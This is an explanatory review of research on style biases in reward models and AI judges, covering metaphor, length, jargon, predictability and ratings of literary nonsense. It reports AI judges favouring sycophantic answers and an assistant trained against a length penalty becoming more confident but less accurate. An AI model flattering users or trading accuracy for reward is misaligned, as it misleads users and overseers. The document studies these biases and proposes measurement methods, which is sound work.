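When 55% of raters prefer the version with a figure of speech, two raters agree only 50.5% of the time. A developer who looked only at agreement would see a rate close to chance, but training can greatly enlarge a preference of that size. To detect it, the developer would have to count how often raters chose the figurative version across many well-matched pairs. Reducing the margin of error to even five percentage points takes nearly 400 independent choices.

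The general readers of the literary excerpts also agreed little on quality. Their kappa (another measure that is 0 at chance) was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers. Developers could therefore learn the MFA-trained readers' taste from fewer labels, though it may not be the taste they want the assistant to have.

### The effect of knowing the author

People often judge a text differently when they think a machine wrote it. In the Czech experiment, readers gave stanzas an average of 2.3 for liking when they believed a person had written them and 1.0 when they believed an AI had. Marklová and colleagues point out that this belief may have affected the ratings, or readers may have assumed that stanzas they disliked came from an AI. Porter and Machery avoided this ambiguity in a second experiment by randomly assigning 696 people to be told that a person had written the poems,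 that an AI had, or nothing about who wrote them. According to a Nature Asia press release, people told "AI" gave lower ratings on 13 of 14 qualities than those told "human", regardless of who had written the poem.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) measured the effect in people and language models. It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, and GPT-4's own versions of 30 of those retellings. The 556 participants and 13 models chose which of two passages better matched the intended style.

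| Labels | People choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the AI text's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among models. The models' explanations also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction version when the text was correctly labeled, but called them excessive when it was labeled as AI. An AI judge's opinion of novel language can therefore depend on the text's stated author.

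This bias could explain part of the gap between experts and lay readers, because experts are sometimes better at spotting AI text. In the study of five-sentence stories, experts identified the author correctly 94% of the time and non-experts 81%, so the comparison was only partly blind. But among Haverals and Martin's participants, correct labels lowered the AI text's share by only 7.5 points compared with no labels. The gap between experts and general readers of the literary excerpts was about 30 points, so recognition alone would explain it only if experts reacted to AI authorship much more strongly than those participants did.

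The bias probably matters less in the preference pairs that developers collect. Models usually write both answers, and if raters know this, the bias can't directly favour either one. It could still have an indirect effect if raters mark down an answer because it contains a phrase they associate with AI.

### Expert taste as one taste among several

A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* suggests that the lay preference for AI poems may simply be a matter of taste. Marco and colleagues likewise doubt that a universal standard of good writing exists. This argument is strong for AI assistants because most of their users aren't trained writers. If those users enjoy a clear, conventional poem more than a difficult one, a rater who chooses the clear poem has served them well.

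The experts' greater agreement doesn't refute this, since people who studied in similar programmes may have learned the same conventions. The experts came to prefer AI excerpts once the researchers had fine-tuned a model on the authors' books, so their standards weren't simply a dislike of AI writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports from interviews that discovering this preference made some expert writers doubt their own sense of good writing.

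Still, an expert's objection can be useful to someone who doesn't share the expert's taste. Editors have read many comparisons to heavy blankets and unsolvable riddles, so they may react to a stock simile as an ordinary user would after months with the same assistant. If so, their judgments would help predict which figures of speech users will tire of. None of these studies followed lay readers long enough to find out whether their taste moves towards the experts'.

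The non-experts' complaints about "pointless adjectives" are a better reason to doubt lay ratings, because they reflect the raters' own standards. If the people who complained also gave the wordy stories high marks, they rewarded something they didn't want. The researchers summarised the comments for the whole group, so it isn't clear how often people did both.

Which experts make good raters also depends on the task. Fiction writers often rejected AI prose that general readers liked, while researchers found AI-edited scientific passages clearer than the originals. Novelists might be good raters for short stories, but people who know about laptops may be better raters for answers about a noisy laptop fan.

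## Controlled tests of style bias in reward models

Style bias is easier to study in reward models than in blind comparisons of human and AI stories, because a researcher can change one feature of an answer and measure how the score changes. Human and AI stories differ in plot, vocabulary and much else, so comparing them can't show how much any one feature affects a choice. In controlled tests, reward models chose long or jargon-filled answers more often than people did. No published test appears to have isolated metaphor or whimsy, although the method would suit both.

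### Two versions of one answer

Comparing the average scores of answers with and without metaphors can mislead, because the two groups probably differ in other ways too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) illustrate this problem using sentiment. If negative answers also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises only typos will seem to penalise negativity. A fairer comparison uses a counterfactual pair, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature.

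Researchers usually have a language model write the second version, and it tends to make other changes along the way, such as correcting typos. When Reber and colleagues had a model reverse the sentiment of answers and then reverse it again, the scores didn't return to their original distribution, so the rewriting itself had affected them. Their solution is to ignore the original answer and compare the two rewrites:

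effect of the feature = score of the first rewrite (feature added) − score of the second rewrite (feature removed again)

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so the typo corrections cancel out. This works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes whether it adds or removes the feature, and if those changes affect the score equally in both versions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method to test length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). They made 100 pairs for each feature as follows:

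1. GPT-4o answers a question, for instance about the benefits of exercise.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature. With jargon, healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to take the feature out.
4. A reward model scores both rewrites.
5. Three people each pick the version they prefer or call it a tie, and the majority decides.

Crowd workers judged most of the pairs. Three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs because those contained answers to research questions about language processing. The authors' expectations may have influenced the result.

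Two measures summarise the choices:

skew = pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's / all pairs

A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. If the model and the majority each chose the figurative version in half of the pairs, but in opposite halves, both would have a skew of 50%, but they would disagree on every pair.

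### Where reward models and people disagreed

The four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the jargon-filled version higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%, so the models didn't favour jargon overall but penalised it much less often than people did. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree in about 48.5% of pairs. The models and people disagreed in more than 50%, so the models' scores gave essentially no indication of which jargon-filled answers people would accept.

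A strong preference isn't always an error by this standard. The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred that version about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority in 40.6% of pairs. The three AI judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

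Some of this disagreement probably comes from noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored the three raters' agreement as 1 if they were unanimous and 2/3 if they split. Raters choosing at random between two answers would average 0.75, or slightly less if they sometimes called a tie. The actual averages were 0.72 for length and 0.74 for sycophancy, so chance may have decided the majority vote in many of those pairs. Agreement was higher for jargon (0.77), lists (0.81) and vagueness (0.86).

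The design of the pairs may help explain why the five features correlated positively with a reward model's preferences (+0.36 on average) but negatively with people's (−0.12). People chose the version with jargon only about a fifth of the time in these pairs, compared with slightly more than half in the reward models' training data. The researchers suggest that a feature is more noticeable when nothing else differs. A rater who would hardly notice a dragon metaphor among several other differences might react strongly to it in a matched pair. People in a controlled test could therefore seem to have different preferences from the people whose labels trained the model, even if they were the same people.

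### Training a preference away

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to add each feature to the rejected answer in existing preference pairs where neither answer had it. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, in some cases mixed with ordinary pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

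| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Every added pair trains the reward model to score the answer with the feature lower, which helps if the model overvalues the feature and does harm if it doesn't. The models hadn't overvalued lists or sycophancy compared with people, so the extra training probably overcorrected. The same method could easily overcorrect for metaphor. A developer would have to leave requests for stories and poems out of the added pairs, or the model might learn to penalize metaphors in every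 kind of answer.

A repaired reward model can also cause new problems once an assistant trains against it. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which researchers subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small Llama model. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of shift. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their repaired reward models on pairs of answers and on RewardBench, neither of which would reveal such a shift. For example, an assistant that lost reward for metaphors might use more jokes or exclamation marks instead.

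### Common words score higher

A study of single words gives some evidence on novelty, which is not one of the five features. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every item in their vocabularies, at least 128,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also tried the question with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

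More common words tended to score higher in all ten models on the "best" question, in eight on "greatest" and in seven on "worst". Pleasant words are common in English, which could explain the pattern for "best" and "greatest". After the researchers accounted for how positive each word was, the pattern appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

This counts against the idea that reward models generally favour novelty, and it fits typicality bias. In Momen and Zarrieß's work, people tended to find metaphors more novel when the words were rarer. One exception was "sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. One model ranked it near the top of its list for the greatest thing ever, and it was among the few words that scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever.

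One-word answers are very different from normal use, and a preference for common words wouldn't necessarily lower the scores of fresh metaphors. "Your processor is a small dragon with too many errands" is novel because of how it combines ordinary words. A reward model could favour every word in that sentence and still give the whole sentence either a low or a high score.

Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models prefer common words because developers build them on language models, which learned to predict common words. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models inherit other biases this way. If the preference for common words has the same origin, raters may not be responsible for it, and changing their instructions might not remove it.

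### Rewards for one model's manner of writing

Reward models may also favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers to real users' prompts was under ten language models. For each answer, they subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's value. This removes much of the effect of how typical the answer is in general and leaves a measure of how closely it resembles that model's writing. They then correlated this measure with scores from five reward models.

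The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, for particular language models. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16% of the variation in how the answers ranked. The measure covers anything that makes text more probable under one model than under others, including vocabulary and formatting, so it doesn't show that metaphor affects the scores. It does suggest that if one model often uses a figure of speech and a reward model favours that model's writing in general, answers with the figure could score higher even if nobody likes it.

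Fein and colleagues also tried to correct biases without retraining the reward model. They compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) on examples with and without a bias. They treated the average difference as a direction and removed it from the activations before the model calculated its score. This reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of the correct option in a list. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

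The correction method didn't solve sycophancy, because corrections that made the models agree less with users' mistakes also made them agree less when users were right. The researchers also classed the preference for particular models' styles as resistant to correction. A preference for metaphor may be resistant too, since the model could represent useful and distracting metaphors in much the same way.

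A bias can also reverse as developers respond to it. An older reward model in this study favoured verbose answers to arithmetic problems, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A finding about metaphor in one generation of reward models might therefore not hold for the next.

### Searching without a list of features

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose features to test, rather than choosing them in advance. The language model examined high- and low-scoring answers, suggested features that might explain the scores, tested them on counterfactual pairs and refined the best candidates. The researchers applied this method to a leading Skywork reward model on 20 topics. They took 17 candidates to a final test, and ten were statistically significant.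 None of the 17 concerned metaphor or whimsy.

This is weak evidence that the reward model has no such bias. The researchers counted a feature as a bias only if the reward model favoured it and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not, so they would have discarded metaphor if both favoured it. The search could also start only from features that appeared in the sampled answers. It found biases on only seven of the topics, such as debugging code and conspiracy theories.

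On many conversational topics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between the words. Such text is highly improbable, so the result is an exception to the rival view that training favours typical text. But extra spacing isn't a fresh use of language, so the result doesn't show a preference for novel language either.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to examining ornate wording in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a model to describe in words why a reward model scored one answer above another. One description of the preferences of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B was "polished prestige style", as in "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy". Another was a preference for plain, direct answers with little embellishment. These preferences are compatible, because formal wording needn't be decorative.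 They tested descriptions for this reward model by adding the feature to one answer and removing it from the other, and both scores moved as predicted in less than half of the tests. The descriptions are therefore better used as ideas for experiments than as findings.

### A direct test for figurative language

The nearest to direct evidence is OpenAI's discovery that one of its own rewards favoured creature words, but this concerns only particular words in one company's system. A general test would need literal and figurative versions of the same answers, matched for content and length. Including both a stock figure of speech and a fresh one would separate a preference for figurative language from a preference for novelty. The examples in each row have the same number of words, and in the experiment each would be one sentence in a longer answer.

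| Task | Literal | Stock figure | Fresh figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Under heavy use the processor gets hot, and the fan speeds up to cool it. | A processor working overtime gets hot, and the fan speeds up to cool it down. | A busy processor is a little dragon, and the fan speeds up to cool it. |
| Advice | Wait until tomorrow before you send the email, because you may regret it. | Sleep on it before you send the email, because you may regret it. | Leave the email on a windowsill to cool, because you may regret it. |
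| Fiction | Overnight a layer of snow covered the village, and nobody went outside. | Overnight a blanket of snow covered the village, and nobody went outside. | Overnight the snow put the village on mute, and nobody went outside. |

Matching the content is harder than matching the length. The dragon sentence leaves the reader to infer that the processor gets hot, so a rater could score it lower for omitting that fact rather than for using a metaphor. Existing sets of figurative and literal sentences may not help. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) pairs a sentence about words that "hung in the air" with one about a banner that literally hung there. These sentences differ in meaning despite their shared wording, which suits a test of surprisal, but a test of reward models needs sentences that express the same meaning in different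 words.

Rewriting twice wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a language model may add words when it inserts a metaphor and lose information when it removes one. So people should check that the two answers in each pair have the same content. Using several rewriting models, as Wang and colleagues did, would reduce the chance that one model's habits caused the result. Half of the original answers should be plain and half figurative, because Reber and colleagues found that adding a feature and removing it can have effects of different sizes.

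Suppose a reward model scores the figurative version higher in 62% of 200 pairs, while the majority of raters prefers it in 51%. (These results are invented.) The standard error of the model's skew is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points, so 62% is about 3.5 standard errors above an even split. The gap between the model and people is less certain, because the human figure also has a margin of error. If the two disagree in 45% of pairs, the standard error of the 11-point gap is

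√((0.45 − 0.11²) / 200) ≈ 0.047

and the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20 points. The experiment would be reasonable evidence that the reward model picks figurative answers more often than people do, but it would say little about how much more often. Detecting a gap of only five points would take more than 700 pairs.

A larger skew still wouldn't prove that the reward model exaggerates people's taste, because people's votes vary from one reading to the next and the model's scores don't. The researchers could address this by using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each score difference into the preference rate it implies. Suppose the differences follow a bell curve and 62% of them favour the figurative version. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the implied preference averages about 52%, close to the human figure. If it is 2, the average is about 59%, which would be a real exaggeration.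 This calculation only works if the model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, and some developers rescale them.

The overall figures could also hide differences between tasks. Raters might choose the figurative version in 35% of explanations, 43% of advice and 75% of fiction, an average of 51%. A reward model that chose it 62% of the time in every task would overvalue figures of speech by 27 points in explanations and undervalue them by 13 points in fiction. If 200 pairs were divided among the three tasks, and the model and people again disagreed on 45% of them, the standard error of each gap would be about 8 points. The experiment could detect the 27-point error but probably not the 13-point one. A developer who saw only the average gap of 11 points might penalise figures of speech everywhere, which would improve the explanations but make the stories worse.

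## Tests of AI judges on literary and nonsensical prose

Unlike a reward model, an AI judge gets its instructions in words. A developer can ask it which answer is better, which is more creative or how literary a passage is, and the wording can change the result. Researchers have tested AI judges on near-nonsense, damaged versions of famous novels and stories with shuffled words. Some judges gave high marks to strange text that made little sense. In other tests, judges tended to favour predictable text, which fits the rival view.

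### Nonsense that sounds literary

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with a deliberately plain scene in which a man walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each out of ten for literary quality. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star, describes his tests of models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest in March 2026.

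The most extreme versions contained phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" and "Photons whispering prayers". Heilig found that the models rated these highly and consistently scored nonsense above plainer text, even with reasoning features switched on.

A low score for the original scene is reasonable, since it has little literary quality and almost any added atmosphere would improve it. The ratings of the versions that no longer made sense are more worrying, but AFP doesn't give the scores. A steady rise all the way to nonsense would suggest that the judge has no limit on strangeness, while a peak at a moderately odd version followed by a slight drop would look more like Berlyne's inverted U.

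The extreme versions also differ from the plain scene in more than their figures of speech. They have rare words, religious terms, missing articles and sentence fragments, so the tests can't show that metaphor accounts for the scores.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in the work, told AFP he wasn't sure that people are so different from the models. The experiments on pseudo-profound sentences partly support him, because people rated random buzzwords well above plain statements. But they were judging profundity, while Heilig's models were judging literary quality. A fair comparison would give people the same sentences and question as the models.

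The models may be able to recognise nonsense and still reward it. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) describes an experiment in which three older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, rated metaphors using the same instructions as people. Their ratings correlated highly with people's, especially for literal statements and nonsensical ones, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the human ratings during training. If newer models have the same ability, a judge that gives "Photons whispering prayers" a high score may recognise that the phrase is meaningless but not treat meaning as a requirement for literary quality.

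Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them, which made some evaluations more favorable and others less so. A high literary rating for an odd phrase can be defended as a matter of taste, but an irrelevant phrase shouldn't change a judgment of an argument. This test is probably closer to assistant training than the literary ratings are, since developers usually ask judges about helpfulness or accuracy. But because the effect went both ways, it suggests that the judges are unreliable more than that they always reward ornament.

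After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects someone at OpenAI modified the chatbot to recognise them. A model could also have learned the phrases from his published work. In either case, a lower score from a later model for an old phrase wouldn't show that the models' preferences had changed, so each round of tests needs new phrases.

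### Damaging famous passages one feature at a time

Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, removed features one at a time from good writing, whereas Heilig added many together. He took short passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and wrote six damaged versions of each. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored every version on a ten-point scale in five separate runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored them once.

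| What Moëll changed | Average loss, DeepSeek R1 | Average loss, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler, fragmented structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Removing metaphors, sensory detail and concrete images lowered the judges' scores by only about half a point, so figurative language was probably not the main reason these judges rated the passages highly. Sentence structure and voice affected the scores several times as much.

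However, the categories overlap. Morrison's *Beloved* opens with "124 was spiteful", which treats a house as a person. The version with simpler vocabulary, "124 was mean", keeps the personification, but the version with a generic voice, in which the house "was haunted", loses it. Some of the penalty for a generic voice may therefore be a penalty for lost figures of speech, in which case the number for imagery would understate how much they influence the judge.

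The effects also varied widely between authors, which the averages don't show. A generic voice lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4, while fragmenting the structure lowered Fitzgerald's by 6.2. With only five passages, replacing one author could change the averages considerably. Moëll's confidence intervals are narrow, but they treat five scores of the same passage as separate observations. They show that DeepSeek R1 scored consistently, but give little idea of how it would score other texts.

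Another difficulty is that a judge that recognises *Beloved* may give it a high score because of its reputation. In an earlier part of the study, DeepSeek R1 named the author or work in its reasoning for four of five literary passages, including all three that Moëll later damaged. Moëll also wrote imitations of five authors on new subjects. These averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals, but he accepts that the imitations were also worse writing.

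Moëll argues that recognition can't fully explain the scores, since they collapsed when he damaged all the features together. But the Morrison passage with all its features damaged begins "The house was bad", which few readers would recognise. A passage with only a few words simplified is still easy to identify, so its fame could have kept its score high. Good passages by little-known writers would make a better test.

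The judge's explanations didn't reliably show what affected its scores. DeepSeek R1 often praised precise vocabulary in its reasoning, but simplifying the vocabulary affected its scores less than any other change. The students who denied that rhyme had influenced them showed a similar mismatch. A developer who relies on a judge's stated reasons to find out whether it rewards metaphor could easily get the wrong answer.

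DeepSeek R1 scored 30 texts, from Nobel laureates' novels to anonymous forum posts. It gave competent news writing about 6 out of 10, although the news texts had the most complex language by standard readability formulas. So the judge wasn't simply rewarding difficulty. A judge that scores this way would be a bad choice for evaluating an explanation of a noisy laptop fan, because the user needs clear, accurate and unremarkable prose.

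Moëll's results are compatible with Heilig's. "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" has an unusual voice and structure as well as strange imagery, and voice and structure affected DeepSeek R1's scores most. Moëll's originals also already scored 9 or 10, so he could hardly test whether extra imagery would raise a score. He had no human ratings for comparison, so the study shows what influenced two models' scores but can't show whether they gave imagery too much weight.

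### Style before plot

*Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models prioritise before a story is written. The researchers wrote 200 short story instructions, 50 each for style, events, characters and setting, and asked six commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, to pick the ones they would use. They ran the main test 2,880 times. Each time, the models picked 20 instructions from an unlabelled list in a new random order.

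The models picked instructions about style 1.78 times as often as those about events, and instructions about setting 1.28 times as often. They picked instructions about characters and events equally often. An average selection of 20 would contain about seven instructions about style, five about setting, and four each about events and characters. All the models ranked the four categories in a broadly similar order, although GPT-4.1 had the strongest preference for style.

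Models may favor style because they write fluent sentences more reliably than they keep a long plot coherent. Jung and colleagues tested this explanation by asking GPT-4.1 in some runs to choose the instructions that would contribute most to the story's quality, and in others to choose those that would be easiest to carry out. When asked about ease, it picked style 11% less often and events 22% more often, so it evidently didn't choose style just because style is easy.

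The study's style category was much wider than figurative language. It included narrative perspective, the order in which a story reveals events, sentence structure, tone and mood, and imitation of named authors. Tone and mood were the most popular choices, and a model could follow an instruction about mood in very plain sentences. The researchers didn't have human writers make the same choices, and planning a story isn't the same as judging one. The study suggests that a model asked for a "better" story may give weight to how the story sounds, but not that it would prefer a version with more metaphors.

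When Jung and colleagues instructed the models to favour experimental choices, the models chose instructions about style about as often as before. They chose fewer instructions about events and characters and 36% more about setting, and the settings shifted from homes and cities towards surreal or extraterrestrial places. The researchers interpret this as a stereotyped idea of creativity, in which unusual surface details replace an inventive plot. An assistant that opens an answer about a laptop with a dragon may be doing something similar.

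### Whether judges favour predictable text

A judge that likes dragons and surreal settings might seem to favour the unexpected. But Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges favour text they can easily predict. They measured this with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

perplexity = exp(average surprisal)

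Text with low perplexity is typical text, at least for the model that does the measuring.

The researchers first measured judges' tendency to favour their own answers. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already voted on. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

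This gap of 52 points probably overstates the bias. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these pairs and the other answer in only 278. If they mistakenly rejected even a tenth of the better GPT-4 answers, those mistakes would make up most of the 278, and GPT-4 would have been right to choose its own answer in those pairs.

To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the judges' choices with people's in each group. They couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, but four of the six open models in the original set favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. So did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they tested later. For most judges, it made little difference whether one of the answers was their own. The researchers concluded that judges favour their own writing because it is familiar to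 them.

As with reward models, the consistency of the judges' choices could explain some of the difference. Predictable answers may also simply be better, but the comparison with people helps account for this, since people's votes should reflect it too.

Familiarity doesn't seem to explain all of judges' self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges checked answers against lists of criteria. Even among the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge, the self-preference ratio (1 means no bias) was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. Self-preference was also stronger for answers that a judge identified as its own.

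In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) studied 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by recent AI models. People and one open-source AI judge rated each story on 11 qualities, including novelty, surprise and creativity. The judge tended to give stories with higher perplexity lower scores on all 11. The relation was moderate for novelty and originality, which one might expect unpredictable text to have, and weaker for surprise and creativity.

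People's ratings also tended to fall as stories became less predictable, but only slightly. The strongest correlation between perplexity and ratings was −0.23, for how effective a story was. The researchers measured perplexity with a different model in this comparison. This modestly supports the idea that readers and AI judges both favour typical text.

As in the earlier study of very short stories, the judge strongly favoured AI writing, whereas people rated AI and human stories about equally creative. AI text is usually more predictable to other models, so the judge may have been responding to some other feature that AI stories share, rather than to their low perplexity. Comparing stories from a single model would help to separate the two explanations, but the judge gave every AI story the maximum creativity score of 5, which left no differences to compare. For the same reason, a developer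 who used this judge to train a storytelling assistant could not tell from its scores which of the assistant's stories was most creative.

The judge's creativity ratings also seem to have measured something different from people's. People's were closely related to their ratings of novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration (how developed and detailed a story was) and had no relation to surprise. On the human-written stories, the judge's surprise scores were almost unrelated to people's (a correlation of 0.01). Such a judge could reward ornate description as detail without rewarding an unexpected image. That would fit part of the original suspicion and part of the rival view.

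### Following judges through training

The studies above examined finished models, so they can't show whether post-training created the preference for predictable text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini investigated whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also teaches it to reward predictable writing. They followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their base models through training to imitate example answers and then preference training. OLMo-2 also had a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

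Training made the stories more predictable. Each version of the models wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The researchers measured surprisal with the other family's base model, so no model scored its own family's stories. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 models had 7.0 to 9.2% less surprisal per token than those from their base model, and stories from the trained Zephyr models had 24 to 25% less. Almost all of this drop came from imitating example answers, not from preference training, so raters' choices can't be its main cause in these families.

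For judging, each version read 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers recorded the probability that it gave to each story being the better one, averaged over both orders of presentation, and fitted the equation

probability of picking a story = a + b × (difference in surprisal) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge favors the more predictable story. For OLMo-2, b was −0.057 in the base model and −0.069 after all its training. For an average pair, which differed in surprisal by 0.40, this preference grew from about 2.3 percentage points to 2.8. Zephyr's b instead rose from +0.024 to +0.076.

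These changes are tiny, but the estimates are quite uncertain because they come from ten prompts. The researchers calculated that the lean could have grown by as much as 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on pairs with very large differences. Even a 2.7-point increase could matter if such a judge labelled preference pairs, since training can enlarge a preference of that size.

The researchers acknowledge a more serious weakness in the design. The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, and later stages produced more predictable stories, so the test can't distinguish a judge that favors predictability from one that favors the polish of later stories. When the researchers controlled for training stage in a subset of longer stories, b for OLMo-2's final judge changed from negative to slightly positive. They therefore draw no conclusion about whether trained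 judges favor more or less predictable stories.

They tried to solve this by making pairs of stories from one Zephyr model that differed only in predictability, in three ways:

- **Asking for an improbable story.** The stories came out no less predictable. The model wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, melodramatic subjects that another model may find easy to predict.
- **Making the model's word choices more random.** This worked, but it damaged some stories. In one, a river that hasn't existed for centuries is also missing from a map it appears on.
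- **Choosing from ordinary stories that happened to differ.** The differences were smaller, and two of the four less predictable stories that the researchers read had serious breaks in logic.

The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge that made the same choices might have been responding to broken logic rather than novelty. This kind of test can't show whether judges penalise originality itself until someone produces less predictable stories that are equally coherent.

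Wataoka and colleagues found that AI judges prefer predictable text, while Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training adds little to any such preference. Both could be true if the preference comes from learning to predict text, as Christian and colleagues suspected of reward models' preference for common words. OLMo-2's base model, which had not been trained on preference pairs, already leaned that way.

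Heilig's results are harder to reconcile with a preference for predictable text, because his strangest phrases must be improbable under almost any base model. A judge could favour predictable text among ordinary answers and still overrate a kind of strangeness that it associates with literature. The wording of the question may also matter, since Heilig asked about literary quality rather than which text was better.

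### How "more creative" stopped working

Nik Khah and Bahreini found that wording had a striking effect when they checked whether their judges could do the task. A judge that picks at random still produces results, but they don't reflect its preferences. Before the main test, they randomly shuffled the words in each of 60 stories and asked each judge to choose between the intact story and its shuffled copy. To pass, a judge had to choose the intact story at least 80% of the time.

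| Judge | Chose the intact story as "more creative" | Chose the intact story as "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after imitation | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitation | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference training | 40% | 98% |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed and every trained model failed. OLMo-2's trained models mostly answered "A" regardless of the order of the stories, so their results were close to 50%. After learning from example answers, Zephyr confidently chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

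The researchers think this version of Zephyr treated "creative" as "unusual" and didn't require the text to make sense. That description would also fit GPT's high ratings for Heilig's phrases. The similarity suggests a shared cause, but a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and GPT-5.4 could behave alike for different reasons. Preference training reduced how often Zephyr preferred scrambled text from 87% to 60%, so the choices in its preference pairs apparently didn't cause this tendency.

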